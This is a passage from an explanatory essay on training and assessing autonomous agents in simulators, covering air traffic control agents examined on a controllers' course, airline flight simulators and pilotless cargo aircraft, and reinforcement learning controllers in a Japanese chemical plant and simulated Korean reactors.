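Controllers on the course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Neither agent broke this rule in the examination runs that the assessors' comments describe. But the college also teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing more. This matters because a radio may fail, a pilot may respond late, or an aircraft may climb more slowly than expected.

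Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 32,000 feet. Aircraft B is coming towards it on the same route, 60 nautical miles away. B is at 28,000 feet and needs to reach 36,000. Each aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so the gap closes by 16 a minute.

An agent tells B to climb to 36,000 feet, expecting it to gain 2,000 feet a minute. After two and a half minutes, B should be 1,000 feet above A, with the two aircraft still 20 nautical miles apart. But B is heavy and gains only 1,000 feet a minute. The agent sees this on the radar and tells B to stop at 31,000 feet. The aircraft pass with 1,000 feet between them, so there is no loss of separation.

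An instructor would still count this as a safety error, because only the second message kept the aircraft apart. If the radio had failed after the first message, B would have kept climbing and passed about 250 feet below A.

A controller using the college's method would at first clear B only to 31,000 feet. If B heard nothing more, it would level off 1,000 feet below A. Once the two aircraft had passed each other, the controller would tell B to continue climbing. B might reach its cruising height a little later, but a lost message would not endanger anyone.

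The assessor noted no losses of separation for Falcon but "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Both agents would have received a perfect score if judged only by how often aircraft came too close.

This distinction also matters for reinforcement learning. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier study whose reward penalised only losses of separation, because an agent trained that way can learn solutions that a real controller would consider extremely unsafe. The paper's own agent trained in the digital twin on much simpler problems, with one or two aircraft. In the collision-avoidance tests, the stated goal was for aircraft to stay 5 nautical miles apart even if they received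 no further instructions.

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, checks for this before it acts. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that Mallard simulates each plan under varying conditions, such as different winds and slow pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes with no further instructions. In the example above, it would reject the climb to 36,000 feet if its simulations included a slow enough climb. Mallard is designed for future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Its developers had tried it on only a few of the course's exercises and had yet to run the full examination.

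### Do the instructors agree?

Carvell and colleagues checked whether examination results depended on who marked them, since that would make the examination a poor test of a machine. They asked instructors to grade 19 recorded scenarios of about half an hour each, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each scenario independently.

The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they put the runs in the same order and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. A second measure, of agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both figures were clearly higher than the chance levels the researchers found by shuffling the scores at random many times. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

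This is better agreement than the 0.26 between the two surgeons who rated operations in the 2024 McGill trial, although the comparison is rough. Graders agree more easily when some performances are much better than others, and performance may have varied more in the air traffic scenarios. In the examination, only one instructor watches each run, so a single grade is less reliable than the average of seven. The assessor can correct for this only partly, by comparing the written reports.

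Agreement among the instructors also doesn't prove that their grades are right. If they all assume that handling one situation well means understanding similar ones, they could all overestimate an agent in the same way.

### What the trainees' recordings were for

The college logs the instructions that trainees give in the simulator and the paths the aircraft then follow. The Bluebird team used these logs to check the digital twin:

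1. They set up an exercise in the twin with the same aircraft, routes and wind as in a trainee's session.
2. They gave the simulated aircraft the trainee's instructions at the same times.
3. Every six seconds, they measured how far each aircraft was from its position in the college's simulator.

The exercises depend on planned conflicts. If an aircraft climbed too quickly in the twin, it might avoid a conflict the candidate was supposed to resolve, or create one the college had not intended. Instructors advised that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally were unlikely to cause either problem. In the three examination exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the team checked the rest by hand. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less.

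Pepper and colleagues compared the twin with 32 trainee runs of each of 31 practice exercises. That makes nearly 1,000 runs, or about 500 hours if each lasted half an hour. The logs would suit imitation learning, and the instructors' grades could help a developer separate good runs from bad ones.

But none of the four agents described here learned by copying trainees. Hawk and Mallard follow rules written by people, Falcon searches for routes, and the reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. The logs instead helped make the simulator accurate and the examination fair.

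A developer who did want to imitate people would probably start with the twin's records of real flights, which are far more numerous and include the instructions of licensed controllers. The college contributed more directly to the agents' skill through its teaching. Hawk's rules came partly from the training materials, and instructors helped to correct them.

### What an agent could pass without doing

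Machine Basic Training covers four of the six competencies. It leaves out communication and human factors, so an agent sends commands as text from a fixed list instead of speaking to pilots. The agent does not have to notice when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. It also does not have to decide which message is most urgent, because the twin allows several messages at once, while only one person can talk on a real radio frequency at a time.

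Some of the remaining work is easier for agents than for trainees. The software updates the flight strips automatically. It also sets the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so agents needn't negotiate new ones when traffic makes the original plan difficult. Developers can switch off the simulated wind if an agent cannot handle it. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) add in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait.

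These omissions let researchers concentrate on the central task of directing traffic safely, but a pass would show less about an agent than about a human trainee. The agent would have shown only four of the six competencies that a trainee must show to pass, in a fictional sector designed for beginners. Even a trainee who passes needs more training before handling real traffic.

Later tests suggest that working controllers expect more than the examination requires. In a November 2026 study, Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed, the gap would take 25 minutes to shrink by 5 nautical miles. In another, Hawk kept giving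 an aircraft headings when it could have let the crew return to their planned route.

To fix its safety problem, Hawk therefore has to recognise which conflicts matter, protect against those, and leave the other aircraft alone. More caution alone will not be enough. The study's findings are preliminary, but they show why a satisfactory grade for controlling on a beginners' course is not the same as a professional's approval.

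### From the examination to live traffic

The course has given Bluebird a harder target than a typical research simulation and criticism detailed enough to act on. The team has also been unusually open about the results, publishing the failures, parts of the assessors' comments and a list of what the examination leaves out. Shield AI gave far less detail when it reported its fighter agent's win rate.

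NATS owns the exercises, which remain private. However, the partners have released an open-source version of the twin, which Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* describes, and are running a public competition to build agents for it. Outside developers can therefore work on a similar problem but cannot reproduce the official examination.

The regulator's standard makes the grades more meaningful, but a pass would not license an agent. Carvell and colleagues still plan to discuss formal rules for AI with the regulator. The teaching case *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical agent that passes Machine Basic Training and then enters a supervised trial in real airspace, which would be a large step because the agent would never have had to speak to a pilot.

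The partners' next step is more cautious. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe plans for a "shadow" trial in 2026. An agent would receive live information about real flights but send its instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft. The data would flow only one way, so the agent could not affect real traffic. The researchers would compare its work with that of the human controllers on duty.

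The twin's accuracy would matter even more in this trial than in the examination. Once the agent's instructions differed from the human controller's, the simulated aircraft would leave the real one's path, and the twin would have to predict what would have happened. Keane and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the project had obtained a live data feed. The partners do not appear to have published any results from a shadow trial.

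The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that the aim was to see how close the project could get to an autonomous controller. Because approval would take a very long time, the partners then planned to step back to more realistic uses, such as software that advises human controllers. Marc Thomas of NATS said they also wanted to encourage regulators to think about higher levels of automation. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) describes the work as modelling and decision support.

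Technology built for the agents has also been used to select people. NATS (2026) announced in January that it had used the digital twin the previous autumn to assess applicants for controller training. Applicants handled realistic traffic while the software measured their safety, efficiency and task completion. NATS will not know how well these tests predict success until the first group has finished at the college and started work.

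## Airline simulators and the pilots who are still in the cockpit

Airlines have trained pilots on realistic simulators for decades, and those simulators can record what a crew does. European rules still require two pilots on any jet in commercial service, and on other commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. This suggests that such recordings do not lead easily to full autonomy, since airliners should otherwise be among the first machines to fly without pilots.

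Small cargo aircraft have come closer to flying without a pilot on board. But their developers describe conventional control software and their own test flights. They do not mention recordings of pilot training, many of which no longer exist.

### What a full flight simulator reproduces

A full flight simulator is a copy of one aircraft type's cockpit, mounted on a moving platform and surrounded by a projected view. Regulators certify these simulators at four levels, from A to D, with D the highest. A Level D simulator matches the aircraft closely enough for an experienced pilot to qualify on a new type of airliner before flying the real one.

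In the essay *Flight Simulators Are Becoming the AI Proving Ground* (2026), an engineer who builds Level D simulators describes how they work. Software calculates thousands of variables for the aircraft's aerodynamics, hydraulics and electronics. The controls push back as hard as they would in flight. Each night, the engineers check the flight model against the data it must match for certification. An instructor can fail an engine, cover the windscreen in fog just before landing, or rewind the session to replay a mistake.

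The engineer argues that a policy could train in the same simulators, because a certified simulator behaves almost exactly like a real Airbus A320. That may be true of how the aircraft handles in conditions that test pilots have measured, but it is less likely to be true of what an instructor acts out, such as radio calls from controllers and reports from the cabin crew.

Training a policy in a Level D simulator would also be expensive. In the essay's hypothetical example, a neural network lands a damaged airliner 10,000 times in a row. At five minutes per landing, this would occupy one simulator day and night for about five weeks. The policy would need only the simulator's flight model, not its cockpit or moving platform.

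### Who may use the recordings

FlightGlobal describes a recording system from the simulator maker CAE that captures cockpit video and sound, flight control movements, and the instrument displays. These recordings are close to the data imitation learning needs. CAE also tested software that flagged when a crew went outside limits the airline had set, which is a simple kind of grader. A CAE vice president expected no privacy problems, because CAE held the data and erased it after the review.

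Boeing handles recordings of simulator training sessions differently from country to country, according to its *Privacy Notice concerning our Flight Simulator Training Session Recording Data Processing Activity*, last updated in January 2024. In the United States, Britain and Singapore, the instructor starts the recording and the crew must consent. The crew can watch it afterwards and protect it with a password, and Boeing deletes it at the end of the day. In China, the aviation regulator requires cameras that record every session automatically. Training centres there must keep the recordings for at least three months, and the pilot's employer and the regulator can obtain them.

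The notice lists only images and sound, so a developer might have to estimate the control movements from video, as SurgVIL did with surgeons' instruments. The crew also consented only to training, so a company that wanted to use the recordings for an autonomous aircraft would probably have to ask them again.

Pilots' unions want stricter limits on the use of pilots' data. In their joint position paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA accept the use of this data to build AI only with "collective specific consent". They also want an agreement to pay the profession for the data's continuing value, and they oppose manufacturers pooling it for commercial purposes. These demands are not law, but unions can write similar terms into contracts with airlines. IFALPA's *Template Agreement on Pilot Self-Assessment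 Systems*, a model contract for software that lets pilots review their own flights, excludes training and checking flights and bars the use of cockpit sound and images.

Training managers have similar concerns. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that they want schools to get a trainee's explicit consent before sharing training data with airlines or other schools. As far as the published accounts show, no comparable group negotiated for the surgeons in SurgVU.

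### An AI instructor that first had to fly

A 2020 essay in Air Facts Journal proposed using machine learning to search thousands of hours of simulator data for bad habits, such as reacting late to warnings or mishandling a stall. An instructor could then focus on problems that are hard to see from the back of the cockpit. ECA and IFALPA write that training organisations increasingly use AI to prepare material and grade performance. The heads of training quoted by Halldale want people to keep the final say over critical assessments.

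The University of Alberta and Delphi Technology Corp, a Canadian flight-training company, wanted software that would spot students' mistakes in the X-Plane simulator, so that one instructor could supervise several students. They began by training an agent to fly.

The agent learned to fly straight and level by reinforcement learning. It received a reward for keeping within 10 degrees of the target heading, a second for keeping the nose level if the heading was right, and a third for keeping the wings level if both were right. Each reward grew as the error shrank.

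The team compared 68 of the agent's flights with 68 flown by a pilot. The agent earned more reward, but it had trained on that score and the pilot may have been attending to other things, so the team did not conclude that the agent flew better. For example, the simplified formula in the published work has no term for altitude, so an agent could hold the nose level and still slowly lose height. The team put more weight on the finding that the agent's actions became more like the pilot's in similar situations as training went on.

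The agent could then serve as a standard for students. A student on her fifth attempt flew more like the agent than another student did on her first, but two students are too few to properly test whether similarity to the agent measures skill.

This project's tutor depended on an automatic pilot, much as the LISP tutor depended on an automatic programmer. But autopilots have been able to hold an aircraft straight and level for about a century, so the project didn't bring autonomous flight any closer. To teach engine failures the same way, the team would first need an agent that could handle them.

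### One pilot at the controls while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. A later step could be to use a single pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

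*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a survey of pilots, earlier research and two experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the experiments, one pilot left the cockpit for up to two and a half hours. The researchers used the simulators to measure what the second pilot contributes, and found several contributions that current equipment cannot replace.

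One of a pilot's tasks is noticing when a colleague is unwell. In an older study the researchers cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A co-pilot can see sweating or a change in skin colour, hear an illogical remark and ask about it. No single instrument could detect all of these signs. Software that looks for odd control inputs would be slow to detect a problem during a cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods.

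In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilot sleeping off duty could not always help quickly, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, that pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

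The second pilot also catches mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the error only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that made up for losing this kind of check.

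Not every result favoured the two-pilot crew. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just returned from a rest. But the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and the experiment had few participants.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying alone is equally safe. They did not show that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems the companies planned to add, so the study could not judge how well those systems would work.

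EASA has since turned its rulemaking to advanced cockpit aids for two-pilot crews, including equipment that monitors pilots' alertness. It would consider smaller crews only after such equipment had proved its value in normal service. AFM.aero, in *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), describes the pause as temporary, says it followed strong opposition from unions, and expects Airbus to continue its research.

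### Cargo aircraft with the pilot on the ground

Autonomous civil flying has advanced furthest with small aircraft such as the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that often carries cargo with one pilot. In September 2026, a Caravan converted by the American company Joby flew 3,199 miles across the United States, as Ryan reports in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (2026). It taxied, took off, changed course around thunderstorms and landed without the safety pilot on board touching the controls, while people on the ground supervised from as far as 2,323 miles away.

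Joby's rival Reliable Robotics demonstrated its own Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport in October. Ryan's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (2026) describes plans for cargo flights to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. The flights are part of a federal programme that collects data for future rules. Daleo's *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (2026) reports that the programme lasts three years and aims to allow some commercial services before certification.

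Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026) reports that the company expects its first approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 18 to 24 months. That approval would cover an autopilot that works from engine start to landing with a pilot still on board. Moving the pilot to the ground would require another approval, which is at least three years away. Reliable's estimates have slipped before, as AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2024) gave 2025 as the expected date for the first certificate.

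A third company, Merlin, is seeking certification in New Zealand for a system that flies from take-off to touchdown. In August 2026, regulators there finished reviewing how Merlin had tested two parts of the software, as Ryan reports in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (2026). One part directs the flight path. The other interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control, which Bluebird's agents do not yet have to do, and turns them into commands for the aircraft. Merlin is also considering bigger aircraft, and in July it agreed with the Israeli manufacturer IAI to explore autonomy for large freighters, according to Ryan's *Merlin, IAI Explore Autonomy for Cargo Aircraft* (2026).

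None of this is full autonomy, because a person on board or on the ground still supervises and can take over.

The developers mention little data from pilot training. Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 hours of automated flying. It acquired the technology by buying a start-up called Xwing, whose system, according to the simulator engineer's essay, was trained partly on high-fidelity simulators. The essay gives no source for this, and even if it is right, training on a simulator is not the same as training on recordings of trainees. Merlin uses machine learning to understand speech. Robert Rose, Reliable's chief executive, told the business aviation association NBAA, "We don't use AI on the airplane."

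### Why the airliner still has two pilots

Much of the progress in automatic flight came from control engineering. In an automatic landing, radio transmitters at the airport mark the runway's centreline and the path down to it. The autopilot measures how far the aircraft is from each and steers to reduce the error. When a radio altimeter shows that the ground is close, the autopilot raises the nose. Engineers can derive these rules from the physics of the aircraft, without recordings of pilots landing. Airliners were landing this way in the 1960s. According to FLYER, Airbus has since flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls.

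The harder task is proving that a system almost never fails. Rose told NBAA that a prototype might fail on one mission in 100, while a certifiable system may fail only once in 100 million hours. Testing alone cannot establish that rate, since 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Even if nothing went wrong in Joby's 800 hours, that would show only that failures happen less than about once every 270 hours.

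Engineers therefore rely partly on backups. If each of two computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

Duplicating a system protects against faults such as a burnt-out component, but two copies of the same learned policy will fail in the same situations. Regulators also expect developers to test software against written requirements, which is hard to do for a policy with millions of learned numbers. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues propose a method for assuring the safety of machine learning systems, using software that helps align an aircraft with a runway as their example. Better methods could make learned policies easier to approve, but for now the testing requirement favours conventional software.

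The simulator engineer calls certification the "regulatory paperwork" that keeps AI from flying an A320. The EASA study suggests there are other obstacles. Its concerns were about cases where the automation has failed or someone has to make an unusual decision, and it treated a working autopilot as a precondition for leaving one pilot alone during a system failure. A system with no pilots would also have to handle the loss of its own sensors and computers.

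Public reluctance probably explains less, because cargo aircraft have no passengers to reassure and still do not routinely fly with nobody on board. Reliable expects to wait at least three years for permission. Unions may have more influence over airliners than over small cargo aircraft. Money also matters. Rutten and colleagues expected no savings from letting one pilot sleep unless regulators also let crews work longer, while Rose argues that on-demand services with small aircraft cannot cover their costs without autonomy.

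Civil aviation is good evidence that an excellent simulator is not enough to produce an autonomous aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the value of simulator recordings, because hardly anyone seems to have tried to learn from them. Simulator sessions contain far more engine failures, fires and bad weather than ordinary flights do. A developer working on emergencies might have learned a good deal from thousands of crews handling the same failure, but Boeing deleted the recordings the same evening.

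## Control-room simulators in chemical plants and nuclear power stations

Airline simulators have so far contributed little to autonomous flight. Developers in the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas, have gone further and used reinforcement learning to train policies on simulators. One has adjusted two valves at a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years. Researchers in South Korea have trained others to start up a simulated nuclear reactor and to cool it after an accident, but none has controlled a real reactor.

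The useful part of the simulator in these projects was its model of the plant. None of the projects reports learning from recordings of trainees. Their policies took over only a small part of an operator's work.

### A practice plant on a computer

An operator training simulator uses a dynamic model to calculate how a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels change from moment to moment. The trainee runs this virtual plant through a copy of the real control-room screens, while an instructor injects faults such as a stuck valve or a failed pump. Yokogawa's *Operator Training Simulator* describes one such product, OmegaLand. Yokogawa, a Japanese control-systems company, has supplied more than 200 of these systems. Crews use them to practise starting up a plant before it opens and to rehearse emergencies.

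Yokogawa also promotes the models for testing new control strategies. A related product keeps the model synchronised with the working plant to predict how the plant will respond.

In *Evolution of control systems with artificial intelligence*, Anderson, Jenks and Parthasarathy, of Microsoft and the engineering company Wood, write that simulators developed to train operators can also train learned controllers, provided that many copies can run at once. A controller typically needs between 300,000 and a million practice steps, so they recommend simplified models that keep the basic physics but run faster. Engineers can also use the fault scenarios from operator training to check whether a finished controller still behaves sensibly when one of its valves is stuck.

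### How a policy learns to run a distillation column

A distillation column separates substances by their boiling points. Steam heats the mixture at the bottom, the lighter substances rise as vapour and condense at the top, and the heavier ones collect below.

Conventional controllers already do most of the work. The most common type, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, sets a valve according to the error e, the difference between a measurement and its target:

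$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here u is the controller's output, such as how far to open the valve. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, and an engineer chooses the three constants K. A PID controller normally links one measurement to one valve. When a large change in the incoming mixture upsets several measurements at once, operators often have to take over by hand.

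NVIDIA's *Spotlight* describes an attempt to automate this kind of recovery. The software company AVEVA sells a plant simulator that its customers use to train operators, among other things. Engineers connected the simulator to Raptor, a reinforcement learning program that NVIDIA had used to design circuits for its chips. The reward depended on whether each action left the plant in a better or worse state.

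The test column separated propane from the lighter gases methane and ethane. The policy controlled the heat supply and the liquid levels at the bottom of the column and in the drum that collects the condensed liquid.

An example with invented numbers shows how such training works. Once a minute, the policy receives the state, which includes the level at the bottom, the share of ethane left in the propane, the pressure, the temperatures and the steam flow. To keep the example simple, its only action is to change the steam flow. The reward for each minute is

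$$r = -\left(\frac{L-50}{10}\right)^2 - 4\max(0,\,x-2) - 0.1\,S$$

L is the bottom level in per cent (target 50), x is the percentage of ethane in the propane (upper limit 2), and S is the steam flow in tonnes an hour.

Suppose a surge has pushed the level to 62% and the ethane to 2.6%, with steam at 9 tonnes an hour. The reward is −1.44 − 2.4 − 0.9 = −4.74. The policy raises the steam to 10 tonnes an hour, which boils off more ethane. Several minutes later the level is 54% and the ethane 1.9%, so the reward is −0.16 − 0 − 1.0 = −1.16. The extra steam lowers the reward at first, then raises it as the level and ethane fall.

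The result depends heavily on the weights. If the engineers had set the weight on steam to 5 instead of 0.1, the first state would score −48.84 and the second −50.16. The policy would then learn to save steam and produce impure propane.

Safety limits should therefore not depend on the reward alone. A separate program could block any change in the steam flow of more than half a tonne an hour within a minute. The plant's interlocks, which are automatic safeguards, would still cut off the heat if the pressure rose too high, whatever the policy's output.

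In the real project, the policy stabilised the simulated column twice as fast as a manual operator. NVIDIA does not say how many disturbances the policy faced or how skilled the operator was. The result comes entirely from simulation, and AVEVA's next step was to arrange pilot projects with energy companies.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa has tested its own learned controller on a working plant. In 2018, it worked with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology to develop FKDPP, a reinforcement learning method designed to need relatively few practice runs. According to Yokogawa (2022), the company tried the method in 2019 on three connected water tanks made for training and flow-control experiments. In 2020, it began a project with the Japanese chemical company JSR, whose synthetic rubber business is now ENEOS Materials.

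The project concerned a column at Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, to save fresh steam. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could upset the balance. An ENEOS manager explains in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that PID controllers and more advanced predictive software had not solved the problem, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

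The companies introduced the policy in stages:

1. They built a model of the plant in OmegaLand, and the policy practised on it.
2. Engineers checked the policy's choices against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. They retrained it if they could not explain what it did.
3. For six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
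4. The policy took direct control of the valves, within limits set by fixed rules. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could switch the policy off.

The main trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met the required standard. At one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, the operators would have made about 3,360 rounds in that time.

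The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff now say that people can learn new techniques by watching it.

After nearly a year of testing, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year, and used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. This steam was only part of the plant's energy use, so the plant as a whole saved a smaller share.

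All these figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The steam comparison is also between two different periods, so other changes at the plant may have contributed to the difference. But ENEOS has used the controller for more than four years, which is good evidence that it works reliably on this column.

It is less clear how well a policy works after the plant itself changes. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but the later account by the plant's staff and Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that began running in April 2022, after the shutdown. If engineers revised the policy then, the year of stable operation reflects their corrections as well as the original training.

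Yokogawa has since moved on to larger installations. It announced that several coordinated policies were controlling the removal of acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the company again built a simulator first, then added the policies in three phases. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its main control system, CENTUM, with AI functions as standard, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (roughly, "CENTUM R7.02 launched with support for AI control and AI estimation").

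### From two valves to an operator's job

The Yokkaichi controller automated one tiring, repetitive task, but operators still have to supervise it, watching the column and deciding when to switch the policy off. They also look after the rest of the unit, respond to alarms, and start the plant up and shut it down.

ENEOS chose the task because it was narrow and had a clear goal, good data and frequent manual work. It left alone the PID controllers that already worked well. The staff would like to use the method next on polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber, but expect it to be difficult.

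Adding more policies of this kind would not necessarily produce an automatic operator, because they can interfere with each other. Kim, Bae and Lee (2023) of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) report this problem in *Strategy to coordinate actions through a plant parameter prediction model*. They divided the start-up of a simulated nuclear reactor among several policies. One controlled the pressure in a tank and another the water level, and both used the same two valves. Sometimes one policy sent a command to open a valve while the other sent a command to close it.

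The researchers trained a separate prediction model for each of the nine possible combinations of actions. When the policies disagreed, the models predicted the state of the plant over the next nine minutes, and the software picked the combination with the best forecast. Human operators make this kind of trade-off routinely, but automating it for just two valves required a separate layer of software.

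### Starting up a simulated reactor

Much of the Korean research uses the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed. It simulates an American-designed pressurised-water reactor of about 930 megawatts. The institute's nuclear training centre published a textbook on the simulator in 1990.

Start-up is an attractive target for automation because operators still do much of it by hand, while a reactor at full power is already highly automated. Kim and colleagues cite a Korean report that attributes 18% of unintended shutdowns during heating and cooling to human error.

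For a doctoral thesis at Chosun University, *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Daeil Lee (2023) trained policies for three operations. One was an early stage of start-up involving the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The tank starts full of water. Heaters warm the water until a steam bubble forms at about 200°C, and the water level must then fall to 50%. The pressure must stay between 25 and 29 kilograms per square centimetre throughout.

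Fixed rules switched the heaters on, while two policies adjusted three valves every ten seconds. The reward for pressure p amounts to

$$r_p = \left(1-\frac{|p-27|}{2}\right)^2$$

It equals 1 at the middle of the permitted range, 0.25 at a pressure of 26, and zero at either limit. The practice run ended if the pressure left the range. Training took about 84 hours on 20 copies of the simulator.

Lee compared the result with PID controllers. Engineers usually find their constants K with a standard procedure, but Lee also had a reinforcement learning program choose them. The table shows how far each method was from its targets on average.

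| Controller | Pressure error, kg/cm² | Level error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| PID, standard tuning | 0.32 | 9.6 |
| PID, tuned by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 6.6 |
| Neural network policies | 0.28 | 8.8 |

The neural networks did better than conventionally tuned PID controllers but worse than PID controllers tuned by reinforcement learning. The PID controllers tuned by reinforcement learning also reached the target level 55 minutes sooner than the networks, although the networks moved the valves less often and would therefore cause less wear. In this test, the simulator was most valuable for improving a type of controller that nuclear plants have used for decades.

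The second operation raised the reactor from 2% to 100% power, at 3 percentage points an hour. Rules taken from the operating procedures ran the turbine and pumps and connected the generator to the grid. The policy chose only whether to wait or to raise or lower the power by adjusting the control rods and the concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons. It kept the power within the permitted band. The simulator did not work reliably at higher speeds, so Lee ran 60 copies at once.

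In a more recent project, a learned policy handled only a small part of the power increase. Lee and Kim, in *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, used a training simulator distributed by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their system took a small reactor from zero to full power in just under eight hours of simulated time. The learned policy diluted the boron, which took almost five hours, and brought the power to 8%. Fixed rules then raised it to 100%.

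The policy held the power within one percentage point of the 8% target, whereas a single rule to dilute the boron whenever one reading fell below a threshold overshot it. The researchers acknowledge that a fuller set of rules might have settled near the target.

### Cooling a reactor after an accident

The third operation in Lee's thesis was the response to a leak of cooling water. After the reactor shuts down, the operator has to lower its temperature and pressure until the normal cooling system can take over. Cooling too fast can damage the reactor vessel, so the procedure limits cooling to 55°C an hour. The policy received 17 readings and controlled valves for steam, feedwater and spray, along with an emergency injection pump and its valve. After more than 800 practice runs, it completed the cooling within the limits in the simulation Lee presents.

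Later work at UNIST suggests that staying within such a limit is harder than one successful run implies. In *Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control*, Seoung, Bae and Lee (2025) trained policies for a leak in which the emergency injection system has also failed. The target cooling rate, 55.6°C an hour, was also the maximum. They compared four rewards and measured how often the policies exceeded that rate.

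With a reward that decreased equally on both sides of the target, the overshoot rate was 62%. Three other rewards that gave no credit for cooling too fast reduced the rate to between 11% and 19%. The reward with the fewest overshoots produced less accurate results overall than one with a rate of 17%, so choosing between them meant trading accuracy against safety.

Even 11% is too high for a limit that protects the reactor vessel. Part of the problem is that the researchers set the target exactly at the limit, so any error on the high side became a violation. A slightly lower target would probably help, though it would slow the cooling. The team also added noise to one signal, which made little difference, but a real accident could also involve failed sensors and damaged equipment.

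Seoung and colleagues note that most earlier studies tested their policies only in the simulator used for training. Such tests cannot reveal the transfer gap. Lee's thesis likewise warns that real plants have noisier signals than the simulator and may behave differently, and calls licensing the biggest obstacle. Nuclear regulators expect proven technology, especially in safety systems, and developers would have to show that a neural network meets the same strict standards as other safety software. None of these studies reports a trial at a licensed power station, not even one in which the policy only gave advice, as one did for six months at Yokkaichi.

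### Why the model mattered more than the recordings

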